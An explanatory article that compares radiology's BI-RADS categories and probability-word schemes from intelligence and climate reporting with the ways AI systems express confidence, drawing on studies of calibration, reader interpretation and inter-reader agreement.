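# Standardized Confidence Categories for AI Systems: Evidence from Radiology Reporting

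## Radiology's reporting categories and how AI systems report confidence

Radiologists who read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) end each report with one of a few fixed categories of suspicion. Most categories have a name, a range of probability that the patient has cancer, and a recommended next step. The American College of Radiology has published this scheme, called the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), since the early 1990s. BI-RADS is a standardized uncertainty vocabulary, which is a closed list of terms or categories, with published definitions, for stating how likely something is.

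AI systems also have to report how sure they are, but they share no such scheme. If a system that reads scans or answers medical questions is 70% sure of its conclusion, it could report "70%", the word "probably", or a category that comes with an instruction. Under BI-RADS, a 70% chance of cancer is "Suspicious", subcategory 4C, and the instruction is to take a tissue sample. The number is more exact, but the user has to work out what to do with it. "Probably" is easy to read, but two readers may take it to mean different numbers. The category specifies what to do but doesn't distinguish 55% from 90%. Few studies have directly compared categories with numbers for AI output, so most of the evidence on this choice comes from radiology.

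### Why radiologists adopted fixed categories

Mammography spread quickly in the United States during the 1980s, and image quality, radiation dose and reporting varied widely between practices. *The ACR BI-RADS® Experience* (Burnside, Sickles and colleagues, 2009) recounts the American Medical Association's complaints that reports too often contained unintelligible descriptions and ambiguous recommendations, and that interpretations were often indecisive. A surgeon could read such a report and still not know whether the radiologist recommended a biopsy.

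The College began work on a voluntary accreditation programme for mammography in 1986 and assigned a separate committee to draft reporting guidelines. The American Medical Association, the National Cancer Institute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the national colleges of surgeons and pathologists joined the effort. Kaplan and Aydemir (2026), in *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?*, date the first edition of BI-RADS to 1992, while Burnside and colleagues give 1993 in their text and 1992 in their references.

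The committee started with descriptors, which are defined words for visible features rather than judgements of how likely cancer is. According to StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, radiologists using the 2013 edition describe a mass by its shape, margin and density. An irregular, high-density mass with a spiculated margin (one with spikes radiating from it) is the most worrying combination, while a round mass with a well-defined edge is more likely to be benign. The committee chose descriptors that earlier studies had found useful for telling benign from malignant findings. In one of those studies, six radiologists read 150 cases, and Burnside and colleagues report that careful cataloguing of features brought generalists up to the level of mammography specialists. That result supports using a checklist of features, but it predates the assessment categories and so isn't evidence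 for them.

The second component addressed the criticism that reports were indecisive. The committee wanted reports to be "decision oriented", so it asked radiologists to end each one with a single assessment category, which came with a matching management recommendation. The committee also considered factors other than probability when it chose the categories. It based "probably benign" on published evidence that follow-up is a safe alternative to biopsy for a clearly defined set of findings. It included "highly suggestive of malignancy" at the surgeons' request, so that women in areas without image-guided biopsy could go straight to an operation that combined diagnosis with treatment.

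The third component is the audit, in which a practice records the category it gave each examination, later finds out which patients had cancer, and compares the two.

Burnside and colleagues quote a 1994 editorial's objection to the vocabulary: "expertise is the heart of the problem, not terminology". The lexicon's developers replied that without standard terms nobody could collect the objective data needed to improve expertise. Similarly, new labels will not make an inaccurate AI system accurate, but if the labels are defined, other people can count how often the system gets them wrong.

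### The categories

The ranges and actions in the table come from the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® Atlas* (2013), except the action for category 6. That action and the wording of category 0 follow the summary of changes in the College's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025). Kaplan and Aydemir report that the 2025 edition kept the ranges for categories 0 to 5.

| Category | Likelihood of cancer | Recommended action |
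|---|---|---|
| 0: Incomplete (need additional imaging evaluation, or need prior imaging for comparison) | None stated | Recall for more imaging, or comparison with earlier examinations |
| 1: Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2: Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3: Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at 6 months, or continued surveillance |
| 4: Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Tissue diagnosis (biopsy) |
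| 4A: Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 4B: Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 4C: High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 5: Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Tissue diagnosis |
| 6: Known biopsy-proven malignancy | None stated | Follow-up with surgeon or oncologist, and definitive local therapy (usually surgery) when appropriate |

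Category 3 covers two percentage points and category 4 covers ninety-three, because the recommended action changes from waiting to biopsy at 2%. The 2025 edition does let a radiologist recommend a different action from the one paired with the category.

Categories 1 and 2 differ in neither probability nor action. Both mean that the radiologist sees no sign of cancer, and the choice between them depends only on whether the report describes a benign finding. The three subdivisions of category 4 differ in probability, but all lead to biopsy. The American College of Radiology hoped the subdivisions would help patients and referring doctors make better-informed decisions, and Burnside and colleagues add that a pathologist who knows the level of suspicion can more easily spot a biopsy that missed its target. In a US mammography report, the subdivisions may accompany the word "Suspicious" but may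 not replace it, according to the College's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Patients can look up the probability ranges in the American Cancer Society's *Understanding Your Mammogram Report*.

### Why category 0 is not a low probability

Category 0 is outside the scale, though a newcomer might take it for the lowest category. The College's table gives a likelihood of cancer for the other imaging results but lists "N/A" for category 0, and a table for family doctors from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) lists "Unknown". Radiologists use the category almost entirely in screening, when they see something they cannot assess from the existing images. For instance, overlapping layers of normal tissue can look like an abnormality on a single view, and another view or an ultrasound scan may show whether there is one.

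Screening data show that it would be misleading to read category 0 as low risk. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) analysed 458,175 screening examinations by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a layered image of the breast. Radiologists gave 38,203 of them an initial category of 0, 3, 4 or 5, and 2,638 of those examinations, or 6.9%, were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. That is more than three times the 2% ceiling for "probably benign". Among the examinations that radiologists passed as normal, the figure was about 0.09%. The 6.9% covers all four categories, but most of those examinations were probably category 0, because the College discourages using categories 3, 4 and 5 at screening.

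Several rules keep radiologists from using the category simply because a case is hard. The radiologist should name the next step, such as a magnified view or an ultrasound scan. US federal regulations (eCFR) also require the radiologist to state why no final assessment is possible. If the missing item is an earlier mammogram, the facility must issue a final assessment within 30 days, whether or not it obtains the old images. In *BI-RADS v2025*, a review of the new edition, Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) stress that a finding that already looks suspicious should go straight to category 4 or 5.

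A single probability does not show whether decisive evidence is missing. An AI system might report 50% because the evidence is complete and evenly balanced, or because it lacks the one document that would settle the question. In the second case, it would be more useful for the system to request the document.

### How AI systems report confidence now

Current AI systems express confidence in four main forms. The oldest is the score from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes such as "cancer" and "no cancer". The classifier computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax commonly converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Raw scores of 2.0 and 1.15, for example, become 0.70 and 0.30. These numbers look like probabilities, but softmax does not ensure that 70% of the cases with a cancer score of 0.70 turn out to be cancer.

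A language model can also write a percentage into its answer. PulseAugur's *OpenAI's GPT-3 learns to express calibrated uncertainty in natural language* summarizes early OpenAI work in which a version of GPT-3 gave an answer along with a statement such as "90% confidence". The percentages matched the model's accuracy well, and moderately well when the questions differed from those in training. The model generated the percentages as text, without using the internal probabilities that a classifier score would come from. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the result shows that the format is feasible but provides little evidence about how current models perform.

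More often, language models hedge in ordinary words, using certainty phrases such as "probably", "it seems" or "I'm not sure". Developers encourage this. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes the guideline "Express uncertainty", according to the list reproduced in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

Finally, a system can abstain by declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Abstention resembles category 0 but is usually less informative, because it doesn't show whether the system lacks evidence that someone could supply or has all the evidence and the case is still close. A radiologist who has a complete set of images must choose a final category even when the case is close.

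None of these forms comes with a published range and a recommended action unless a developer adds them. A classifier score or a stated percentage on its own is a raw probability, and the other two forms do not give a probability.

### Four measures

Researchers judge both radiologists and AI systems with a handful of statistics, each of which answers a different question.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true. If a system labels 100 answers "70%" and 70 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Categories can be checked the same way. Kaplan and Aydemir cite a large series in which about 34% of category 4 findings and 81% of category 5 findings were cancer. The category 4 figure fits its stated range, but the category 5 figure is well below the stated 95%,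 although Kaplan and Aydemir present both as support for the ranges. For breast MRI, Minichetti and colleagues collected studies with cancer rates of 2.5% to 14.2% in category 4A, 21.4% to 41.2% in 4B and 77.2% to 83.3% in 4C. These rates fall within the stated ranges except at the upper end of 4A.

A system can be well calibrated without being useful. About 0.66% of the tomosynthesis examinations belonged to women with cancer, which is the base rate, or how common the condition is in the population under study. A program that printed "0.66%" for every woman would have been perfectly calibrated overall, but it would not have helped anyone decide whom to call back.

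*Kappa* measures agreement between readers beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 mammograms, each calls 20 of them suspicious, and they agree on 90. If they had assigned their labels at random, they would have agreed on about 68 (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In practice, kappa varies with what the readers are judging. In a study of contrast-enhanced mammography that Kaplan and Aydemir describe, it was 0.66 for the type of enhancement and 0.25 for a newer descriptor, "enhancing asymmetry". Readers with a high kappa can still be wrong, because they may make the same mistakes.

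*Positive predictive value* is the share of cases with a positive result, or in a certain category, that have the disease. The value depends on what counts as positive, so the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures* distinguish three versions. In the tomosynthesis data, the value was 6.9% among women with an abnormal screening result, 32.2% among those whose radiologist then recommended a biopsy (2,429 cancers in 7,546 examinations), and 35.5% among those who had a biopsy.

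It also depends on the base rate. Screening in that study detected 87.4% of cancers and correctly cleared 92.2% of women without cancer. In a population where 10% of women had cancer, a test with the same two rates would have a positive predictive value of about 55% instead of 6.9%. A category with a fixed range can therefore become miscalibrated when a hospital or an AI developer applies it to a different population.

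*Recall rate* is the share of screened people called back for further tests. In the tomosynthesis examinations it was 38,203 out of 458,175, or 8.3%. Experts consider 5% to 12% acceptable, and three quarters of the radiologists in the study fell within that range. A low recall rate is good only if missed cancers do not increase, so recall rate should be considered together with the cancer detection rate.

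### Five working parts

BI-RADS combines five working parts, each of which could succeed or fail alone:

- Fixed words give every reader the same definition of a term such as "probably benign".
- Assignment is the step where a radiologist decides which category a particular case belongs in.
- Cut-points, such as 2% and 95%, divide the probability scale.
- Linked actions attach a recommendation to each category.
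- Audit compares the categories with what later happened to the patients.

Evidence that one part of BI-RADS helps does not show that the other parts do. Two radiologists may both know that "probably benign" means a risk of at most 2% and still disagree about whether a given mass belongs in category 3 or 4A. Better definitions would not resolve that disagreement. In data from Onega and colleagues, radiologists recalled 10.3% of women after ordinary digital mammography and 8.3% after tomosynthesis, using the same BI-RADS categories. The two groups of women were not identical, but the vocabulary cannot explain the gap. An AI developer who adopted only the BI-RADS vocabulary would have no grounds to expect the effects of its linked actions or audits.

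## Whether fixed definitions make probability words mean the same to everyone

Mammography is unusual in having official terms for uncertainty. For most other scans, radiologists choose their own phrases. One may write "suspicious for metastasis" (a cancer that has spread) and another "cannot exclude metastasis", usually without a number, so the referring doctor has to guess how likely each thinks it is. To reduce this kind of ambiguity, radiologists, intelligence agencies and climate scientists have all published lists of phrases with percentages.

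### How doctors and patients read the same phrases

In 2003, Khorasani and colleagues asked radiologists and referring clinicians to rank common phrases by the certainty they convey. The two groups agreed on only one of 15 phrases, "diagnostic of", according to *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* (Farmer, Bourne and colleagues, 2020). *How certain are radiologists* (Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues) gives the number of phrases as 12, but *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty*, a later paper which Khorasani co-wrote, also gives 15.

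Ranking can exaggerate disagreement, because two people may have nearly the same percentages in mind for "probable" and "likely" and still put them in opposite order. Lakhani and colleagues therefore asked radiologists at a teaching hospital to place 26 terms on a five-point scale, from below 10% to above 90%. The 54 who replied mostly agreed to within a step, with a standard deviation between 0.4 and 0.7 of a step for most terms. "Consistent with" averaged 4.60 out of 5, "probably" 3.70 and "may represent" 3.07. Diagnostic Imaging's *How is terminology between radiologists and primary care providers interpreted?* describes a similar result, with most radiologists and primary care doctors agreeing on ten terms. The answer bands in that survey were broad, though, so answers of 52% and 74% would have counted as agreement.

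Radiologists agree much less when they have to choose a phrase than when they have to rate one. In *Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty*, Shinagare, Lacson and colleagues (2019) asked 142 radiologists which phrase they preferred for each of six levels of certainty. The most popular phrase for "high likelihood" was "most likely", with only 31% of the votes. For complete certainty, 45% chose "consistent with". Overall agreement was 0.217 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa. A doctor who reads "consistent with" therefore can't tell whether the radiologist uses the phrase only for complete certainty or more loosely.

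In a survey described in Diagnostic Imaging's *Communication emphasis churns lexicon polemics*, 20 radiologists and 20 internists also differed significantly in the probabilities they attached to 11 modifiers. These were the most common modifiers in 250 chest X-ray reports from Stanford Hospital, and the survey listed each one next to a diagnosis of either heart failure or lung cancer.

Radiologists seldom use the phrases that they and referring doctors understand in the same way. *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology* examined 5,598 abdominal imaging reports from one hospital, of which 2,071 contained a certainty phrase. Only 119 of those, or 6%, used one of the three phrases with good agreement between the two groups ("diagnostic of", "represents" and "unlikely"). The most common phrase was "likely". Some of the departure from the three agreed phrases is unavoidable, because a radiologist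 who thinks a diagnosis is 70% probable can't honestly use any of them.

Patients increasingly read these reports as well. *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* (Ridley, 2016) describes a survey in which 115 patients waiting for scans and 59 radiologists estimated the chance of cancer implied by ten phrases. The two groups differed significantly on eight. The median patient took "consistent with metastatic disease" to mean a 51–75% chance, while the median radiologist took it to mean 76–99%. For "suspicious for", the medians were 26–50% and 51–75%. The median patient read "probably metastatic disease" as 100% and "diagnostic for metastatic disease" as 76–99%, while radiologists put those two the other way round. Patients and radiologists therefore differed even on "diagnostic for", the one phrase on which doctors agreed in 2003.

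Still, most probability words have similar average meanings in different populations, according to a synthesis of 20 studies and 52 expressions cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). The main exception is "possible". Language models differ from people in how they interpret such words, according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026). A stable average is useful to someone designing a scale, but it doesn't help an individual doctor much, because the doctor or the radiologist who wrote the report may understand a word very differently from the average person.

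### Five terms with percentages and no instructions

The best-known set of fixed definitions in general radiology has five levels. Panicek and Hricak developed it in 2009, and their department includes it in every report, as they describe in *How sure are you, doctor?* (2016). Lakhani and colleagues reproduce the scale: "consistent with" means above 90%, "suspicious for" or "probable" about 75%, "possible" about 50%, "less likely" about 25%, and "unlikely" below 10%.

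Radiologists used far fewer expressions of certainty after the lexicon was introduced. In 2007, before it existed, radiologists reporting 396 prostate MRI scans used 49 different expressions for how certain they were that a tumour had grown through the capsule around the prostate. In 2011, they used the lexicon's terms in 85% of 213 reports. In the other 15%, they described where the tumour lay in relation to the capsule without using a lexicon term. Comparing two years can't rule out other causes for the change, and the figures don't measure how surgeons interpret the five terms.

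The lexicon defines likelihood but, unlike BI-RADS, attaches no action to it. Suppose a radiologist thinks one breast finding has a 1% chance of being cancer and another has an 8% chance. Under BI-RADS, the first is category 3 and the patient returns in six months, while the second is category 4A and the patient has a biopsy. Under the five-term lexicon, both are "unlikely", and the referring doctor must decide what to do about each. The lexicon also gives round figures where BI-RADS gives boundaries, so the lexicon has no rule for a finding at 60% or 85%.

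A lexicon that covers every diagnosis can't have one recommended action per word, because the same probability can call for different actions. A 25% chance of a broken hip calls for another scan at once, while a 25% chance that a lump is one kind of harmless cyst rather than another may call for nothing. BI-RADS deals with one disease in one organ, so its committee could work out what to do at each level of risk. Developers of general-purpose AI systems would face the same difficulty as the writers of a general lexicon.

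The two schemes also differ on what "probable" means. In the lexicon it means about 75% likely, but a "probably benign" finding in BI-RADS is benign at least 98% of the time. A patient who knows only the everyday sense of "probably" could reasonably imagine a one-in-four chance of cancer. The referring doctor can avoid that mistake by relying on the category number and its linked recommendation, but a patient would need someone to explain them.

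Official categories don't remove hedging from the rest of the report. In one collection of mammography reports, terms of uncertainty appeared in 4.3% of reports in categories 1 and 2, 11.0% in categories 0 and 3, and 10.5% in categories 4 and 5.

### Voluntary uptake of a certainty scale

A definition can only help if writers use it. One academic health system introduced a certainty scale that radiologists could insert at the end of abdominal imaging reports, and tracked its use. Between April 2019 and March 2021, they wrote 124,501 such reports, of which 81,281 (65.3%) contained a certainty phrase. Radiologists included the scale in 82 of 2,310 reports with such phrases (3.6%) one month after the launch, and in 1,862 of 4,644 (40.1%) by the end of the two years.

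That is an elevenfold rise in the rate, but most reports that needed the scale still lacked it. Individual radiologists varied enormously in how often they used it, and they added it less often to ultrasound and X-ray reports than to CT reports. The odds that they added it were 4.5 times as high when they had used one of the recommended phrases, so the scale was most often missing from reports with nonstandard wording, where readers most needed it. The investigators concluded that hospitals would probably have to build the scale into report templates.

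An earlier pilot with 12 volunteers had a smaller effect on word choice. The volunteers received a list of terms to use and terms to avoid, which mostly matched their existing habits. Recommended terms rose from 80.0% to 85.8% of the certainty terms they used.

In a survey at a cancer centre, *Communication in radiology* found that 86% of referring physicians, who read the reports, were receptive to a standard lexicon, against 69% of the radiology specialists who write them. This is understandable, since a standard lexicon restricts radiologists' wording and mostly benefits referring physicians. The matter is still unsettled, and in June 2026 a task force of academic radiologists was still proposing standardized reports, according to *Diagnostic Uncertainty & Improving Diagnostic Certainty in Radiology* (DeSimone, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

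A developer can restrict an AI system to a fixed list of probability terms and attach the scale that defines them to every answer. But the scale only helps people who look at it. Psychologists have tested whether people do, using vocabularies from outside medicine.

### Two questions in an intelligence report

Intelligence analysts encountered this problem decades before radiologists wrote about it. In the 1950s, Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, found that colleagues who had jointly approved the phrase "serious possibility" had meant anything from 20% to 80% by it. In 1964 he published a scale on which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a history on the CIA's website.

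The current US rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published as *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must express likelihood with one of two parallel sets of seven terms. The table shows the first set next to the scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change issued for its 2007 report.

| ICD 203 term | Range | Climate panel term | Range |
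|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | Below 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | Below 33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | Above 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | Above 90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | Above 99% |

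A definition fixes a word's meaning only within the organisation that issued it. "Unlikely" means a 20–45% chance to a US intelligence analyst and a chance below 10% to a radiologist using the five-term lexicon. The climate panel's ranges overlap one another, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

ICD 203 distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which people often confuse. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is, which depends on the evidence, the reasoning and the analyst's understanding of the topic. An analyst might judge that a government has a roughly even chance of falling, with high confidence after years of good reporting or with low confidence after one rumour. The probability is the same in both cases, but in the second a new report could easily change it. The directive forbids analysts to put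 a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A paper from the National Intelligence University describes questions from senior readers who were confused when assessments combined the two.

BI-RADS category 0 partly covers incomplete evidence, but the five-term lexicon has no term for it. The climate panel uses both confidence and likelihood language, and scholars still disagree about how to combine them. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill proposed a more systematic way to do so, and a critic advised the panel not to adopt it. Bradley and colleagues defend the proposal in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025).

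### A table elsewhere or numbers beside the word

The climate panel prints its table of definitions in its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether this is enough for readers to understand the words as intended. They recruited 223 people from a US university community and showed each 13 sentences from the 2007 report, such as one describing more frequent heat waves as "very likely". For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the panel meant, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence.

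The control group saw only the probability words. A second group saw the panel's table first and could reopen it at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range next to the word in every sentence, one with the panel's full range and one with a narrower range inside it.

The table helped a little. With it available, 13.5% of participants' ranges lay fully within the official ones, compared with 6.1% in the control group. These figures exclude "more likely than not", which wasn't on the panel's official list. People in both groups interpreted the terms as closer to the middle of the scale than their official definitions. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, although the panel defines it as more than 90%.

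Printing the range in the sentence helped more. It cut the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53%, in the first two groups combined, to 41%. The median reading of "very likely" rose from 86% to 90%, and that of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, still above the official ceiling of 10%. The experimenters may have made the negative terms harder than necessary. To get enough examples, they rewrote four of the panel's sentences, and three of the rewritten sentences contained double negatives, such as a claim that it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent".

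Later experiments repeated the comparison with more people. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the panel's terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended, and printed ranges brought the readings closer to the definitions. The ranges also made the readings more alike across languages.

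Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test with ICD 203, whose ranges don't overlap. The 924 participants, mostly Australians who had signed up to hear about a research project, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One group saw the probability words without their ranges, a second could click to see the table of ranges, a third could hover over a word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the word.

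The main measure was how much a participant's range overlapped with the official one. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 percentage points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%. Average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the linked table, 40% with hovering and 66% with brackets.

Wintle and colleagues also counted how often a participant's best estimate fell within the official range. They report these figures for the 2012 and 2014 studies too, so the experiments can be roughly compared.

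| Experiment | Words alone | Table available | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, 2009 | 47% (pooled with the table group) | – | 59% |
| US national survey, 2012 | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| Multi-country survey, 2014 | – | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, 2019 | 59% | 64% | 82% |

In the two experiments that separate all three conditions, making the table available changed agreement by −2 and +5 percentage points compared with words alone, while printing the range raised it by 9 and 23 points. Agreement levels differ between the experiments because they used different vocabularies, sentences and participants, but agreement was highest with the printed range in both.

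The main reason is that people rarely look up the definitions. In the 2014 survey, participants opened the table only about one time in eight. In the 2019 experiment, 47% of those with a link clicked it at least once, and they did so for an average of two sentences out of eight. Even among those who clicked, overlap rose only to 44%, far below the 66% for brackets. These results cast doubt on the usefulness of a scale at the end of a radiology report, although such a scale is on the same page as the words it explains, and none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

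The bracket condition is arguably too easy. The experimenters asked what the authors meant by "likely" while the answer was printed next to it, so participants could simply copy the numbers. Readers could do the same in practice, which raises the question of what the word is for. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of the 2019 data, cites a later experiment in which 1,202 people read an assessment that used NATO's scale. Agreement was better with ranges, either alone or alongside words, than with words alone. The numbers seem to account for most of the improvement, but many readers prefer words, which is a reason to keep them.

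### Definitions that fit ordinary usage

Besides printing numbers, an organisation can raise agreement by moving its cut-points to match how people already use the words. Budescu describes how colleagues asked Americans what four of the panel's terms meant in daily use, calculated new boundaries from the answers, and checked them against Australian and British responses. About 40% of those responses were consistent with the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the official ones. That gain is about as large as the one from printed ranges in the 2014 survey, and it doesn't depend on readers looking at the ranges.

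Basing boundaries on popular usage works poorly at the ends of the scale, where medicine often needs precision. People interpret extreme terms as closer to the middle, which makes "very unlikely" too broad to identify a risk of 1% or 2%. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the most extreme ranges. In BI-RADS, the recommendation changes from follow-up to biopsy at 2%, and no everyday word marks that point, so a scheme that needs such a cut-point has to teach readers the number or print it.

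Even when readers understand the range a word stands for, the word can convey more than a probability. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments on low-probability terms, with 4,150 participants. In one, participants took "unlikely" to mean about 24% on average and "there is a small possibility" to mean about 19%. Yet 48% of them thought that a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". "Unlikely" draws attention to reasons why something won't happen, while "a small possibility" draws attention to reasons why it might. In another experiment, participants inferred more scientific agreement from a projection with a 10–33% probability than from the same projection with "unlikely". A radiologist who writes "cancer is unlikely" and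 one who writes "there is a small chance of cancer" could therefore leave patients with different impressions, even if both follow the same definition.

Published definitions mainly affect writers. At one hospital they reduced 49 expressions to a handful, and they give auditors a standard to check reports against. Readers' interpretations hardly change until the range is printed next to the word, and even in the most favourable experiment, about a fifth of best estimates still fell outside the range. For an AI system, the evidence supports writing "likely (55–80%)" at every use over writing "likely" with a link to a glossary. This is an inference from experiments on climate and intelligence sentences, which measured how people interpreted the words, not what they decided to do.

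## How consistently radiologists assign the same case to the same category

Printing "55–80%" beside the word "likely" helps a report's reader, but its author must still decide whether the word fits a particular case. To measure how consistently radiologists make that decision, researchers show several of them the same images and calculate kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance. For the final BI-RADS category, kappa mostly falls between 0.3 and 0.5, which is conventionally called fair to moderate agreement. Kappa depends on the number of categories and the mix of cases as well as on the radiologists.

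### Kappa on a small table

Suppose two radiologists sort the same 100 mammograms into three categories.

| | B: benign | B: probably benign | B: suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: benign | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| A: probably benign | 8 | 10 | 7 | 25 |
| A: suspicious | 2 | 7 | 16 | 25 |
| Total | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

The two radiologists agree on 66 of the 100 cases, those along the diagonal (40 + 10 + 16). Each calls half of the cases benign, so if they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would both have called a case benign 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). They would have agreed on each of the other two categories 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). Chance agreement is therefore 37.5%, and kappa is (0.66 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or 0.46.

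Now suppose an analyst uses the same answers to check only whether the radiologists agreed on the need for a biopsy. "Benign" and "probably benign" become one class, so the 16 cases that the radiologists split between those labels count as agreements. Observed agreement rises to 82%, chance agreement to 62.5% and kappa to 0.52. If the analyst instead checks whether they agreed on the need for anything beyond routine screening, "probably benign" merges with "suspicious", and kappa is 0.60. Kappa is higher for the screening question, despite more disagreements (20 against 18), because that question divides the cases evenly, which lowers chance agreement to its minimum of 50%.

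The mix of cases can affect kappa more. In the earlier two-category example, kappa was 0.69 when each radiologist called 20 of 100 mammograms suspicious. If each had called only 6 suspicious and they still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.11, because two people who nearly always say "normal" would agree on about 89 cases by chance. For this reason, Rosenkrantz, Ginocchio and colleagues (2016) calculated percentage agreement alongside kappa in *Interobserver Reproducibility of the PI-RADS Version 2 Lexicon*. PI-RADS is the prostate counterpart of BI-RADS, with five levels of suspicion.

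### What training changed

In September 1999 Wendie Berg, a radiologist at the University of Maryland, ran a one-day course on BI-RADS with 54 test lesions, 19 of them cancers. Bassett, Lewis and colleagues, including Berg, compared the answers of 23 practising physicians before and after the lectures with the consensus of three experienced breast radiologists (*Does Training in the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) Improve…*, 2002). Agreement with the experts on the final assessment rose from a kappa of 0.31 to 0.45. About 65% of the participants moved closer to the experts, 22% didn't change and 13% moved further away, according to AuntMinnie's *One-day BI-RADS course improves feature analysis in breast imaging* (2002).

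The participants also recommended more biopsies. The average rate rose from 73% to 88% for malignant lesions and from 43% to 51% for benign ones, so the average participant recommended biopsy for about three more of the 19 cancers and about three more of the 35 benign lesions. There was no net change in the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a reader's ratings separate malignant from benign lesions regardless of the reader's threshold for biopsy. The course therefore seems to have lowered the participants' threshold without making them better at distinguishing malignant from benign lesions. That may still be an improvement, since a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy.

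The course had less effect on how participants described what they saw. Kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.41 for the margins of masses, from 0.36 to 0.44 for the shapes of calcifications (tiny calcium deposits), and from 0.35 to 0.36 for the distribution of calcifications.

The study's design probably inflated the results. Participants saw the same slides before and after the lecture, and no comparison group saw them twice without being taught. The slides were also unusually clear examples of each BI-RADS feature. When 11 participants retook the test two to three months later, their scores had slipped somewhat, but 82% of them kept their improvement on the final assessment.

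The experts were also an imperfect standard. When the three of them read the lesions independently, their kappa was 0.51 for category 2 and 0.50 for categories 4 and 5 together, but only 0.04, close to chance, for category 3. Category 3 means follow-up instead of biopsy, so it is the category where a different choice would most often change the patient's care.

The Dutch screening programme started training its radiologists in BI-RADS because they varied substantially in how they used the final categories. Timmers, van Doorne-Nagtegaal and colleagues (2012), in *A dedicated BI-RADS training programme*, gave 55 radiologists one set of 30 mammograms before the training and a comparable set afterwards, and measured their agreement with an expert panel. The two sets contained different images, so the radiologists could not do better on the second by remembering the first.

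| Dutch readers | Kappa before | Kappa after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 30 new screening radiologists | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 25 experienced screening radiologists | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

A p-value of 0.14 means that if the training had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven. The new radiologists' gain is harder to explain by chance. An easier second set is also an unlikely explanation, because it should have raised the experienced radiologists' scores too, and those scores didn't improve.

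Training didn't improve agreement among experienced prostate radiologists either. Rosenkrantz and colleagues had six of them, from six hospitals, score 40 MRI scans. Each then received a list of the cases in which they had differed from the majority, and the group debated the unresolved cases online for two weeks. When they scored another 80 scans, agreement was no better. All six had already used the scheme for about six months, and two had helped to develop it, so they may have had little left to learn from the definitions. Health Imaging's *Radiologists agree on thyroid features using TI-RADS* reports that less experienced readers of thyroid ultrasound agreed with one another more than experienced readers did. The researchers suggested that experienced readers may have drawn on their own past cases without realising it.

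### Agreement on recall and agreement on the category

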